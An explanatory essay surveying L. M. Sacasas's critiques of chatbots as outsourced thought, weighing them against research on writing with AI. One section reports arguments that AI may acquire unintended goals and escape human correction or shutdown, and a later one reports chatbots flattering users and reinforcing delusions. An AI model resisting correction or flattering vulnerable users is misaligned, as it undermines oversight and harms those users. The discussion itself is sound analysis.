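# L. M. Sacasas's essays on ChatGPT and large language models as outsourced thought

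## Sacasas, his newsletter and his essays on AI

L. M. (Michael) Sacasas is an essayist who writes about technology and the moral life, mostly in a newsletter called The Convivial Society. Since early 2023, much of his writing has been about ChatGPT and other chatbots that run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what words come next. Sacasas asks what becomes of people who let a machine find their words, do their remembering, make their judgments and carry their responsibilities. He calls this outsourcing, or sometimes delegating. Public debate about these systems tends to focus instead on jobs, errors, cheating, or the chance that a future model escapes human control. Sacasas thinks that some work forms the person who does it, and that such work is worth doing even when a machine does it better.

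Sacasas's day job is running the Christian Study Center of Gainesville, Florida, one of thirty or forty loosely affiliated centers that bring the Christian intellectual tradition to universities. He calls himself "an independent scholar of technology and society" in his newsletter's description, which Newsletterly's *L. M. Sacasas* reproduces.

Sacasas told the editor Zachary Davis in Wayfare's *What Are People For* that this interest began when he was a graduate student in theology and read *The Way of the (Modern) World* by the sociologist Craig Gay. Gay wanted to know why many Christians profess a faith and then live as though it made no difference. He argued that more teaching would not fix this, because economic, political and technological structures train people's habits before they have thought about anything. The book gave Sacasas a reading list (Lewis Mumford, Hannah Arendt, Martin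 Heidegger, Jacques Ellul) and convinced him that good intentions do not protect people from the effects of their habits. That conviction still underlies his AI essays and is why he has so little patience with the advice to use chatbots wisely.

Sacasas wrote a blog, *The Frailest Thing*, which eventually became the newsletter, and several essays for *The New Atlantis* between 2018 and 2020. By August 2024 *The Convivial Society* had more than 34,000 subscribers. It is free to read, with optional paid subscriptions to support it. Sacasas has described his writing as an attempt to lead readers to other people's books, and long stretches of some of his AI essays are quotation. Much of what passes for his view of AI is therefore someone else's view of schools, cars or television applied to AI, and readers have to check case by case whether it still holds.

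### Ellul, Illich and convivial tools

The newsletter's title honors two books, Ellul's *The Technological Society* and Ivan Illich's *Tools for Conviviality*. Ellul, a French sociologist, argued that modern societies had come to organize every field of life around the most efficient method. Sacasas draws on Ellul mainly to identify what he opposes. In Connective Tissue's *Achieving independence for the sake of mutual interdependence*, he called a convivial society "something opposed to the technological society."

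The alternative comes from Illich, a priest, historian and social critic who published *Tools for Conviviality* in 1973 and had learned from Ellul. Illich used "tool" broadly enough to include schools and hospitals. A convivial tool works at a human scale of speed, size and power and leaves its users more capable, while an industrial tool supplies them with a product or service and leaves them dependent on the supplier. In *Render Unto the Machine* (2023), Sacasas quotes Illich's summary that people need "tools to work with rather than tools that 'work' for them." Illich also thought that institutions that begin by helping people work against their original purpose once they grow past a certain threshold.

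Sacasas's favorite illustration is satellite navigation. On any single trip, GPS gets the driver there faster and makes the driver feel more capable. After years of such trips, the driver can no longer get around town without it. A map and compass also get people where they are going, but using them takes effort and teaches a skill. The loss from GPS is easy to miss and hard to argue about because it never shows up on any one trip. Illich saw the same pattern in burial, which families and neighbors once handled at home and undertakers now sell as a service.

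Sacasas stresses that Illich wanted people to be competent so that they could help one another, not for the sake of rugged self-reliance. Someone who can do nothing without a professional or a device has little to offer a neighbor.

It is not obvious how a chatbot fares by this standard. Brake's *The Anti-conviviality of Generative AI* describes Illich's concern as whether the user controls the tool, or the tool and its maker control the user. Sacasas told Davis that a convivial tool is one that anyone could take up, learn to use and master. A chatbot is easy to take up, since it accepts instructions in plain language and people can use it for almost any purpose. It does worse on mastery, and on what the user can do once it is off.

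At a 2026 festival panel published by the magazine Comment, Sacasas said that the one reason he keeps a smartphone is an app that identifies birds. It has trained him to hear and name them, and he hopes it will prove a crutch he can set aside, so that he can teach his children without it. By this example, whether a tool is convivial depends on whether the person ends up needing it less, even if it uses AI. A student who has a chatbot explain one proof and then works out the next alone is therefore using a convivial tool, at least on that occasion. Sacasas has since become less willing to treat that as the whole answer, and by June 2026 he was arguing that AI is an environment rather than something people pick up and put down like a hammer.

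### How a language model produces text

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. Software splits the text so far into tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. The model passes these through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "the cat sat on the," for example, "mat" gets a high probability and "treaty" a tiny one. The program picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again for the next one. The probabilities come from training, in which an algorithm works through an enormous quantity of text, has the model predict each next token, and adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. This produces a program that continues text. To make it a chatbot, developers train it further,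 rewarding answers that human raters prefer and, in newer models, answers that a computer can check. The design, called the transformer, dates from a 2017 paper. ChatGPT followed in late 2022, and OpenAI reported nine hundred million weekly users by February 2026, according to The Yale Review's *What Was AI?*.

Sacasas described the process in much the same way in a 2023 podcast interview with the magazine Plough. He called LLMs very elaborate prediction machines, said people have "thrown a mathematical web around language," and added that nothing like understanding occurs at any point. His description doesn't establish that conclusion. "Predicts the next word" describes what the program puts out and what its first stage of training rewarded, but not what the network has to work out internally to predict well.

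The AI essays don't rely heavily on the point, however. In *Do Not Resign From Life*, three years later, Sacasas grants for the sake of argument that machines can think and reason, and asks why he should therefore stop doing so himself.

### The essays in order

These are the main pieces on chatbots and language models up to June 2026.

- February or March 2023: *The Prompt Box is a Minefield*, on lonely users and on chatbots as "automated sophists"
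- Spring 2023, before 9 May: *Apocalyptic AI*
- 2023: *Render Unto the Machine*
- Summer 2024: *Re-sourcing the Mind*
- December 2024: *Life Cannot Be Delegated*
- Early 2025: *The Cat in the Tree: Why AI Content Leaves Us Cold*, which opens the newsletter's sixth volume in the index at Bored Reading
- Late 2025: *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*
- Early 2026: *Owning Our Words*
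- April 2026: *AI as a Christian Heresy*, an essay for Comment that RealClearReligion listed on 20 April
- 2 June 2026: *Do Not Resign From Life*
- 16 June 2026: *AI Is Not Conscious, But It Is Becoming Our Unconscious*
- 22 June 2026: *Your AI Is Not a Tool*

Sacasas's essays on AI all relate to what he calls the labor of articulation, the effort of putting a thought or feeling into words. He holds that this effort also shapes the thought or feeling.

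### AI risk and the end of modernity

Sacasas began writing about chatbots when much of the public discussion was about whether they were becoming sentient. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, had declared the company's model LaMDA sentient, and in February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sent a reporter messages professing love. In *The Prompt Box is a Minefield* Sacasas mentions the fear that such systems are becoming sentient and may threaten humanity, but writes, "Such concerns are not my interest here." He was alarmed because people badly want others to know them and a great many are lonely. A machine that simulates attention can do harm under those conditions whether or not it is sentient.

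Sacasas was more forthcoming in an interview with Plough. He said that AI is not conscious, but he was unsure what to make of people who thought it might kill everyone. His interviewer cited an informal poll of prominent figures, whose estimates of the chance of human extinction ran from 2 percent to above 90. Sacasas recalled the journalist Ezra Klein reporting a median estimate of about 10 percent for some grave, possibly existential harm. He found that figure alarmingly high and thought it was fair of Klein to ask, in response, why not stop building AI.

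But he also suspected a publicity motive. Fear of a product advertises its power, and critics who take a company's claims at face value help sell it. His example was GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model that the company at first declined to release in full, citing possible misuse, and then, as he remembered it, released a few weeks later. OpenAI actually announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released it in stages, with the full model arriving that November. That schedule is about what one would expect from people who were worried and then became less so, which makes it poor evidence of a stunt.

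One of Sacasas's own observations is another difficulty for the publicity theory. In June 2026, in *Do Not Resign From Life*, he wrote that anti-AI feeling had grown and that advertising one's product as a world-historical threat had turned out to be bad marketing. The warnings may have been failed marketing, but sincerity becomes the simpler explanation if they lose the companies goodwill and some employees keep issuing them. Sacasas did allow in 2023 that some of these people truly believe what they say.

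In *Apocalyptic AI*, Sacasas tries to explain what the fear of AI is really about. The essay consists of ten numbered fragments, many of them quotations, and he presents it as provisional, so any reconstruction is tidier than the original. He begins by using "AI", following the scholar Kate Crawford, to mean a whole industrial and cultural formation, including its politics, its money and the hopes people attach to it, rather than particular techniques.

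He then turns to the historian David Noble, whose book *The Religion of Technology* (1997) traces modern engineering to Christian hopes of transcendence. Noble meant literally that technology and religion grew up together in the West and never separated. In the chapter on AI, he quotes researchers and enthusiasts who looked forward to minds without bodies and to a successor species. The computer designer Danny Hillis was "not overly perturbed" by the thought that something better might replace us. Sacasas adds that the Enlightenment kept the structure of the Christian story but changed the names, so that Providence became Progress, Heaven became Utopia, and Grace became Technology.

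His main claim is that two commitments drove modernity, one to the individual human person and the other to overcoming the limits of being human, and that they were never stable together. For a long time the second seemed to serve the first, but now it threatens to do away with the person it was supposed to benefit. In his view, AI is apocalyptic only in the old Greek sense of an uncovering, because it reveals the end of the modern world rather than causing it.

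Sacasas therefore argues that people who fear a new, alien superintelligence are mistaken about where the danger lies. In his account, modern culture long pictured the human being as a disembodied mind exerting rational control over matter, and the people most attached to that picture now worry that a man-made disembodied mind will control them in the same way. *Render Unto the Machine* makes a similar argument about alignment. Safety researchers worry about AI that is not "aligned" with human values, but Sacasas replies that the economic system AI serves was already "unaligned" because it made people conform to inhuman standards of speed and scale.

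The sociologist Mark Carrigan discussed the essay in *AI as modernity's last stand* in May 2023. He writes that he was skeptical at first, but the idea kept coming back to him. He takes it further than Sacasas does. He reads the story of humanity losing control of a superintelligent machine as a kind of mythology, in which the machine stands for modernity itself running out.

Sacasas says that AI can be read as a last effort to prop up failing institutions, or as modern logic pushed to absurdity. This is suggestive, and some of it may well be right as social history, but it is hard to test because it is difficult to think of a use of AI that would fit neither description. He has since leaned toward the first reading, telling Connective Tissue that AI is a conservative technology. He was borrowing from Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the first chatbot in the 1960s and thought computers had arrived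 just in time to save old bureaucracies from having to change.

None of this answers people who think loss of control is a real danger. They argue that companies will build systems more capable than people at most tasks, that training may give those systems goals nobody intended, and that people may then be unable to correct them or switch them off. Someone can accept all three claims and still believe that human beings are embodied creatures and that progress is a false god. Explaining where a fear came from does not show that it is mistaken. Carrigan's version has the same problem, since a story can express an anxiety about modernity and also be an accurate forecast.

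If anything, Noble's material supports the opposite conclusion. If some of the people building these machines would be content to see them replace us, that is another reason to worry about the machines.

Sacasas writes that the fears must not be understood "ultimately" as fears of superintelligence, which allows that they might be that as well. His concerns could also be connected to those of safety researchers, since people who have handed their judgment over to AI will be poor supervisors of it, but he doesn't make this connection in *Apocalyptic AI*. Nor does he draw a practical conclusion from the most relevant passage he quotes there, an exchange from a 1972 conference on Arendt's work. The philosopher Hans Jonas told Arendt that modern enterprises tend toward final, irreversible situations, and that people who do not know what is ultimately desirable "should at least abstain from allowing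 eschatological situations to come about." Arendt agreed. Read in 2026, that is a fairly direct argument against building a machine that might end human control, and it holds whether or not modernity is expiring.

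## Writing as a way of finding out what one thinks

Sacasas makes his main argument about language in *Re-sourcing the Mind*, from the summer of 2024. He had been reading an essay in *The Hedgehog Review* by the philosopher Matthew Crawford, who had met a man who used ChatGPT to write a toast for his daughter's wedding. Sacasas doesn't much mind people using a large language model to fill out forms or answer tedious email. But a toast is more personal, and he thinks a father who has ChatGPT write it gives up more than a chore.

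He does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who asks an LLM to write something personal hands over the labor of articulation along with the typing.
2. That labor shapes what a person thinks and feels.
3. So a person who hands it over misses something that would have formed them.
4. People find this more tempting the less they carry in their own memory.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The father might start with "kind," see that it isn't quite right, remember something his daughter did when she was nine, and end up with a thought about her that he didn't have that morning. Sacasas writes that "articulation is not dictation," rejecting the everyday picture of writing in which the father already has the feeling and needs only the words that match it. The father is also writing for her and the guests, which requires honesty and attention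 to them. Sacasas acknowledges that the idea echoes the philosopher Charles Taylor. For the third premise he borrows a phrase from another philosopher, Talbot Brewer, who said in a conference talk that dependence on LLMs takes the self "out of play." Sacasas heard this from a friend who was there.

Sacasas leaves out the end of Crawford's account. The father gave ChatGPT some facts about his daughter and liked the toast it produced, but he decided not to use it and wrote his own, apparently sensing why he should without having to hear the argument.

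### Thamus, Theuth and the charge of moral panic

Sacasas begins the essay with the complaint about writing in Plato's *Phaedrus*. Socrates tells of the god Theuth, who invented writing and offered it to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus answers that an inventor is a poor judge of his own invention. He says that people who rely on written marks will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being so.

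Sacasas points out that even if Plato was wrong about writing, it doesn't follow that today's critics of technology are wrong too. Defenders of new technology like to draw that conclusion, citing this story as the first moral panic. A more modest version of their objection is that intelligent critics often see a loss clearly and miss the gain that comes with it.

In *Technopoly*, the media critic Neil Postman agreed with Thamus about memory but conceded that Thamus was wrong to believe writing would be "nothing but a burden." Postman called him a one-eyed prophet, and added that modern societies are full of the opposite sort, who see only what a technology will do and never what it will undo.

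Sacasas endorses this standard but says little about the gains. He grants that LLMs are a real technical achievement and that many people find writing intimidating, then turns to the losses. His own case shows how hard it is to weigh gains against losses. He mentions that the essay grew as he wrote it, apparently as evidence that putting ideas into words generates thought. But he was writing, the practice that Thamus expected to weaken the mind. As the economist Johan Fourie (2026) observes in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, one capacity declined and a larger one became possible. A comparable skill could develop around chatbots, though for now that is only a hope.

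### How outsourcing comes to seem reasonable

Sacasas is more interested in why anyone would think of using an LLM for a wedding toast than in what makes LLMs technically possible. He borrows the term "plausibility structure" from the sociology of religion, where it refers to the social conditions that make a belief easier to hold. He uses it to ask what people must already believe, or what their lives must already be like, before a new device seems sensible. He adds that using a tool may also lead people to believe things that justify using it. AI companies help make such uses seem sensible. During the 2024 Olympics, Google ran an advertisement in which a father uses its Gemini chatbot to help his daughter write a fan letter to an athlete.

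One of these conditions is the state of ordinary work, which Sacasas had described a year earlier in *Render Unto the Machine*. He argued that AI replaces people most easily where institutions have already made them behave like machines. If a job consists of ticking boxes and producing documents that nobody needs, people will be glad to see it automated. He also used Illich's idea of "disabling professions," which teach people that they cannot manage without the services they sell. People who have learned to doubt their competence will welcome a machine that takes over.

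Sacasas illustrates the point with a couple of hours he spent trying to get help from a credit card company. He dealt with an automated system, then several people who followed a script, and finally someone who took responsibility for his problem. He doesn't blame the people who followed the script, because the company required it, but they were the ones a machine could most easily replace.

His other example comes from Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI at work. Mollick predicted that managers would use AI to write performance reviews, and that the reviews would look better than before. He also predicted that people would send documents written mostly by AI to inboxes where AI wrote most of the replies, and that nobody would then feel that the work mattered.

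The performance review doesn't quite fit the theory. Mollick described reviews as boring to do but meaningful when a person does them. A manager who has to write one must decide what she thinks of an employee's year, and she may not have decided until she tries. This is the labor of articulation, even though the document is bureaucratic. Sacasas ends his essay by advising readers to let the machine have whatever bears its stamp and to keep everything else, but the performance review shows that people can't tell which tasks to keep by how tedious they look.

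### Which parts of writing matter

The first premise treats writing as a single task that a person either does or hands over. Fourie divides it into seven tasks and gives an initial view of each. The last column of the table below applies them to the toast.

| Task | Fourie's starting view | In the wedding toast |
|---|---|---|
| Putting settled content into grammatical form | Often safe to delegate | Fixing the sentences |
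| Making a vague idea explicit | Forms the writer, in learning and discovery | Working out what he wants to say about her |
| Producing alternatives | Useful only with criteria for comparing them | Trying other openings |
| Criticizing and revising | A plausible place for people and AI to work together | Noticing that a line is flat or untrue |
| Selecting and checking | The author stays accountable | Deciding what is fit to say |
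| Designing the narrative | Part of judgment | Choosing which story to tell |
| Practicing | Today's text cannot show its value | Getting better at this kind of speech |

A father who types "write a toast for my daughter's wedding" and reads out the result has handed over nearly all of these tasks, but he keeps most of them if he writes two pages about her and asks for help cutting them to three minutes. Prompting can also be articulation, depending on how much the person puts into the prompt. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) cites earlier research in which writing with AI weakened people's sense that a text was theirs, and requiring longer prompts partly restored it.

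A psychotherapist who commented on Sacasas's essay made a similar distinction. A friend and her husband were having difficulties with their adult daughter, and the husband wanted to use the therapist's exact wording in a letter to the daughter. The therapist refused and instead gave him a list of things to consider, such as telling the daughter he loved her and asking what still made her angry, leaving him to find the words himself.

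Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, draws a comparable distinction for researchers. Delegation is routine if it doesn't affect the substance of the author's judgment, and cognitive once the author uses the model's output to decide which claims, sources or interpretations should count. Mirończuk permits cognitive delegation as long as the author can understand, justify and defend the resulting claims. Sacasas asks for more, because the father could understand and defend every sentence of a machine-written toast without having worked anything out for himself.

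Whether the writer or the model drafts first also matters. Fourie argues that a writer who begins with a generated draft will judge every alternative against it, and will often stop early because an acceptable text already exists. He admits that nobody has tested this on scholars. Related evidence includes a 1991 experiment in which engineers who saw an example design reproduced its flaws even after being warned about them. Crawford's father had read ChatGPT's toast before he wrote his own, so it may still have influenced what he wrote. Fourie advises writing one's own account first, however roughly, and using the model afterward. He discloses that he used several AI models to draft and revise his own paper.

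Fourie also tries to quantify the tradeoff. An author who has B hours for an argument, and who takes v hours to write each version and s hours to check it, can examine n = B / (v + s) versions. If she has forty hours and each version takes seven to write and one to check, she can examine five. If a model cuts the writing to one hour, she can examine twenty, and the best of twenty should beat the best of five, provided she actually checks them.

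He weighs this gain against the author's judgment, J, which fades without practice. Next year's judgment is (1 − δ)J, where δ is the rate of fading, plus whatever she adds by putting problems into words herself, revising, checking sources and getting feedback. The value of a piece of work is its quality today plus ω times next year's judgment, where ω is how much anyone cares about that future judgment. An editor deciding on one submission may set ω near zero, but a university teaching first-year students should set it well above zero.

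This makes sense for scholars and students, but it gives an odd answer for the toast. A father may give one or two such speeches in his life, so better judgment for the next one matters little, and by this reasoning he should use the better text. If that seems wrong, it is because the benefit Sacasas has in mind comes that same week, when the father works out what his daughter means to him and tells her. Fourie mentions that readers may value an essay as an encounter with its author, but he concentrates on outcomes he can measure.

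Even people who are relaxed about outsourcing tend to agree about such cases. The blogger Andy Masley argues that thinking usually produces more things to think about, so chatbots won't leave people with less thinking to do. But *Outsourcing thinking*, a January 2026 blog post that criticizes him, quotes his list of exceptions, which includes anything that expresses care and presence for someone else. People still disagree about how much of life belongs on that list.

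### Speechwriters and second languages

People with money or high office have long had others write for them. Fourie notes that ghostwriters and secretaries could always turn a few instructions into a finished letter, and that language models differ from them in price and scale. That is mostly right, although a good speechwriter also asks questions and makes the speaker decide what he believes. A chatbot can do this if asked, but by default it tends to produce a finished text.

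Borrowed words must be a problem only when the speaker hasn't lived with them long enough to mean them. Couples say wedding vows that someone else wrote centuries ago, and few people think this makes them less involved in what they say. Sacasas can hardly object to borrowing, since he wants people to memorize other people's words so that they will have something to draw on. A father could live with a generated draft long enough to mean it, though the convenience of having one makes this less likely.

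The gains are clearest for people who write in a second language. In Fourie's example, a researcher with good data needs three hours to write a page of English that takes a native speaker one. He cites a survey of researchers in eight countries. Among those who had published one paper in English, researchers from countries with low or moderate English proficiency were about 2.5 times as likely as native speakers to report a rejection over their English. Sacasas's argument is no reason for such a researcher to avoid using a machine for the English, because she can still do the labor of articulation in her own language.

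*Outsourcing thinking* objects that changing the phrasing changes the message. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. The researchers had three commercial models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars in light of an expert's comments. The models shifted the meaning considerably, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. A small Claude model, asked to edit the grammar, reversed this by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The three models were small and cheap, and better ones should make fewer such mistakes. But a person who needs help with English is less likely to notice when the help has changed her meaning.

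### Experiments on writers

Sacasas states the second premise in a weaker form, that articulation shapes thought, and a stronger one, that it "constitutes our perception of the world." The stronger claim is hard to reconcile with rejecting a word because it doesn't fit, since the writer must already have some sense of what the word should express. The argument depends only on the weaker claim, for which there is decent evidence.

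Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, which Fourie describes. They gave 2,582 people a writing assistant whose suggestions favored one side of a public question. People who saw the suggestions ended up about 0.4 points closer to the assistant's side, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. Reading the same arguments as fixed text changed people's views less. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced, and warning them beforehand made no measurable difference. Composing a text evidently affects what the writer believes, even when some of the words come from elsewhere. This supports the second premise but complicates the third, because the participants were still forming views as they wrote, and the assistant was influencing those views.

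Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial with 100 Americans, who wrote about whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot. Of these, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and the rest had it write much of the essay. Neutral essays were nearly 70 percent more common with heavy use, and heavy users more often said that their essays were less creative and not in their own voice. The chatbot may not have caused the neutrality, since participants chose how heavily to use it, and those with no strong view about money and happiness may have been the most willing to let it write.

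The study that drew the most attention, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), is smaller. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab divided 54 participants into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools. Each person wrote three short essays in separate sessions while wearing a cap that recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG). The researchers measured how strongly signals from different parts of the scalp were linked, interviewed the writers, and had teachers and an AI judge score the essays.

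The writers without tools showed the strongest and most widespread brain connectivity, followed by the search-engine users and then the ChatGPT users. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from what they had finished minutes before. In a fourth session, 18 of the participants switched conditions. Those who went from ChatGPT to writing alone still showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, a lingering effect the researchers called "cognitive debt." The participants who had been writing alone showed better recall and wider brain activation when they used ChatGPT.

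Kosmyna has tried to calm the coverage. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* she says the study did not show "dumbness in the brain," and that high connectivity can indicate inefficiency or overload as well as engagement. The neuroscientist Adam Green points out in the same article that people in the fourth session were returning to a topic they had already written about, which might explain the difference. The researchers call the results preliminary on their project page.

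Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) are harsher in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They calculate that a study of this design needed about 159 participants. They could not tell how the researchers had corrected for running as many as a thousand statistical tests, and they found that the paper's discussion of one fourth-session result on quoting contradicts the result it reports. They also note that search-engine users could quote their essays as well as people who had no tools, which fits poorly with the idea that cognitive debt grows as people delegate more.

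Participants' low sense of ownership may also just be accurate, since an essay written largely by ChatGPT is less theirs. Their trouble quoting their essays supports Sacasas's argument better, because it suggests that the words never really passed through their minds. But remembering a sentence is a poor measure of having thought about a subject. Stanković and colleagues note that the interviewers also asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but that the paper doesn't report the answers. The paper's claim of lasting harm is also based on a sample of 18 people.

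In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) ran an even smaller pilot, with 24 college students. Some students got no chatbot, some got unlimited use, and some, as a compromise, got at most three prompts with answers of up to 100 words. The essays were about equally good. In the limited group, 62.5 percent would have submitted the essay as their own independent work, compared with 25 percent in the unlimited group. That is a difference of only about three people, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Fourie's advice. Oddly, the students with unlimited access spent more time writing.

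### Memory and the temptation to delegate

The fourth premise explains the essay's title. Sacasas thinks people began to store their memories outside themselves when they took up writing, and that digital databases pushed this past a critical threshold. Classical rhetoric counted memory among its five parts, partly because speakers need something to draw on. He quotes the playwright Richard Foreman, who feared that people with instant access to everything were becoming "pancake people," spread wide and thin. In Sacasas's view, people who remember little feel inadequate when they have to speak, so they turn to a language model.

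The idea that expression depends on what one has memorized has some merit. *Outsourcing thinking* describes how its writer, while studying jazz piano, could improvise only the same few riffs until a tutor explained that good improvisers learn many tunes by heart. Although memory makes people better at expressing themselves, it doesn't follow that they turn to chatbots because they lack it. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a study in which students who struggled with writing were more likely to adopt AI text wholesale, while those who enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking. This finding fits what Sacasas says about inadequacy, but it doesn't bear on memory.

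Sacasas presents the link as a contention and allows that the feeling of inadequacy may have many sources. The wedding toast is a poor example of the source he emphasizes. A father has decades of memories of his daughter, more than almost anyone else in the room. If he is tempted to use ChatGPT, he probably lacks practice or confidence, or likes that it is free and takes a minute. Scholars' rapid adoption of these tools suggests that well-read people feel the temptation too.

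As a remedy, Sacasas proposes that people "re-source" their minds by choosing what they remember as carefully as they choose what they follow online. Someone who knows some poems and stories by heart will have more to say at a wedding, even if they find a chatbot just as tempting.

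## Fluent text without a speaker

Sacasas makes three easily confused complaints about chatbots. The first is that they are persuasive without any regard for the truth, which makes them dangerous to lonely people. The second is that nobody answers for the text they produce. The third is that they demoralize people, who see a machine doing what they spent years learning to do and wonder why they bothered. Even a perfectly truthful chatbot would produce text that nobody stands behind, and it might demoralize more people as it became more capable.

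### Automated sophists

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. Although Weizenbaum insisted that it was no therapist, some professionals thought it could replace one. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. He wrote that brief exposure to the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people." The tendency to treat a computer as a person became known as the ELIZA effect.

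Sacasas retells the story in *The Prompt Box is a Minefield* and questions Weizenbaum's diagnosis. If Sacasas is right that people need others to know them, and that many are too isolated for this, those who confide in a chatbot may be less deluded than lonely, and unable to resist the impression that something is listening. His example is Replika, a companion chatbot whose subscribers could have erotic conversations with it. In early 2023 the company ended these conversations after a legal challenge in Italy. The journalist Samantha Cole reported that users were in crisis. One user said it was like losing a best friend, and moderators of a Replika forum posted suicide prevention resources.

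ELIZA is weak evidence for the premise about isolation, since nothing in the story suggests that Weizenbaum's secretary was lonely. Replika fits better, although its users were hurt by losing a chatbot they had come to depend on, which a company could take away overnight.

A friend of Sacasas's called ChatGPT an AI-powered sophist. The sophists taught rhetoric in ancient Greece, and Plato accused them of arguing either side of a question equally well without caring which was true. Sacasas thinks chatbots have a similar command of language but no intentions, good or bad. He worried most that they would reinforce the darkest thoughts of already fragile people. He also worried that companies would train them on personal data to influence people individually. He had doubted the strongest claims about targeted political advertising, but a machine that could hold a conversation worried him more.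 His remedy is friendship and hospitality, which he admits seems inadequate.

His fear for fragile users has held up well. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs. But such harm seems uncommon. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of health records at a large medical center that linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of patients. Of these cases, 61 percent involved people in their first episode of psychosis.

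There is still little research on how often chatbots cause such harm. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found 119 relevant articles. Only seven were about psychosis, and those were mostly conceptual. Another 36 dealt with emotional dependence on chatbots, which correlates with mental health symptoms. The correlation doesn't show which comes first, and Sacasas's own premises imply that unhappy people will seek chatbots out. Diel and colleagues also cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. With so many users, some would be in distress whatever the software did, so the estimate doesn't show how many people ChatGPT harms.

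Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that the harm arises when a vulnerable user talks to a chatbot that makes things up and tends to agree with whatever the user says (sycophancy). Sycophancy fits the comparison with sophists better than Sacasas's emphasis on missing intentions. In the *Gorgias*, Plato has Socrates call rhetoric a kind of flattery. Chatbots flatter partly because the raters whose preferences guide their training tend to like answers that agree with them. Companies can reduce this flattery, so the charge of sophistry applies more to how they train chatbots than to language models as such.

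### Who owns a generated letter?

Sacasas's complaint in *Owning Our Words* would apply even to a chatbot that was always right. The essay takes its central phrase from *The Edge of Words* by Rowan Williams, a theologian and former Archbishop of Canterbury. Williams argues that the ethical default in conversation is that the other person "must be assumed to own their words." Sacasas takes this to mean that speakers have a stake in what they say and will take responsibility for it. Williams is especially interested in moments when people struggle to express themselves, because the struggle also reveals something to the listener.

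Sacasas draws on the farmer and essayist Wendell Berry's idea that language is accountable only if the people who use it are. In "Standing By Words," Berry examined the published proceedings of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in which officials discussed how to tell the public about the risk of a meltdown. They could not bring themselves to say that a lot of people were in extreme danger. Berry blamed a professional ideal of objectivity, under which they had learned to leave themselves out of what they said.

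Sacasas then asks how people could own the words a machine produces for them. He tentatively suggests that nobody owns such text and this may be why it can feel uncanny to read.

Berry's officials disowned their words even though they were human, so having a human speaker doesn't guarantee ownership. Perhaps, then, a person can own words that a machine drafted. Suppose a landlord has a chatbot write a letter to a tenant promising to fix the boiler by Friday, and she reads and signs it. The tenant can hold her to that promise as if she had written it herself. She has a stake in the letter and has taken responsibility for it, so she owns it by Sacasas's definition. If she had signed it without reading it, she would still be responsible, but the tenant could fairly complain that nobody had really made him a promise.

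Now suppose the tenant's mother dies, and the landlord signs a generated letter saying that she, the landlord, has been thinking of him all week. Her signature is enough to make a promise, but it can't make a statement about her feelings true. If she hasn't thought of him, she has told a small lie and is answerable for it. If she has, the letter is honest, though he might still be disappointed to learn that it was generated. He had assumed that she looked for the words herself, and he misses that labor of articulation even though he still has someone to hold responsible.

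Generated text has no owner until someone adopts it as their own, and people can do this with most kinds. Sacasas's complaint is strongest where nobody does, as when a chatbot comforts or advises a lonely person with words that nobody has read beforehand.

### Meaning without an author

The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel deny that a text needs an author to mean something. In *ChatGPT* (2023), they begin with Michel Foucault's claim that texts acquired authors only in the modern era, because people wanted someone to hold responsible. We credit the *Iliad* to Homer without knowing who composed it, and they say people in its own time didn't need to know. Following Roland Barthes, they argue that readers make the meaning of a text and afterward attribute it to the author. They also draw on the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that words get their meaning from how they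 differ from other words. A dictionary, for example, defines words using only other words. On this view, a model trained only on text has all it needs to produce text that makes sense.

Gunkel, in *Does Writing have a Future?*, later called such texts "literally unauthorized" but denied that they are meaningless or bullshit.

Sacasas could accept nearly all of this. The letter about the boiler means the same thing whatever produced it, but the tenant also needs to know whether anyone is coming. Foucault's history even supports Sacasas. If people invented authors to have someone to hold responsible, they will presumably still want that when a machine writes.

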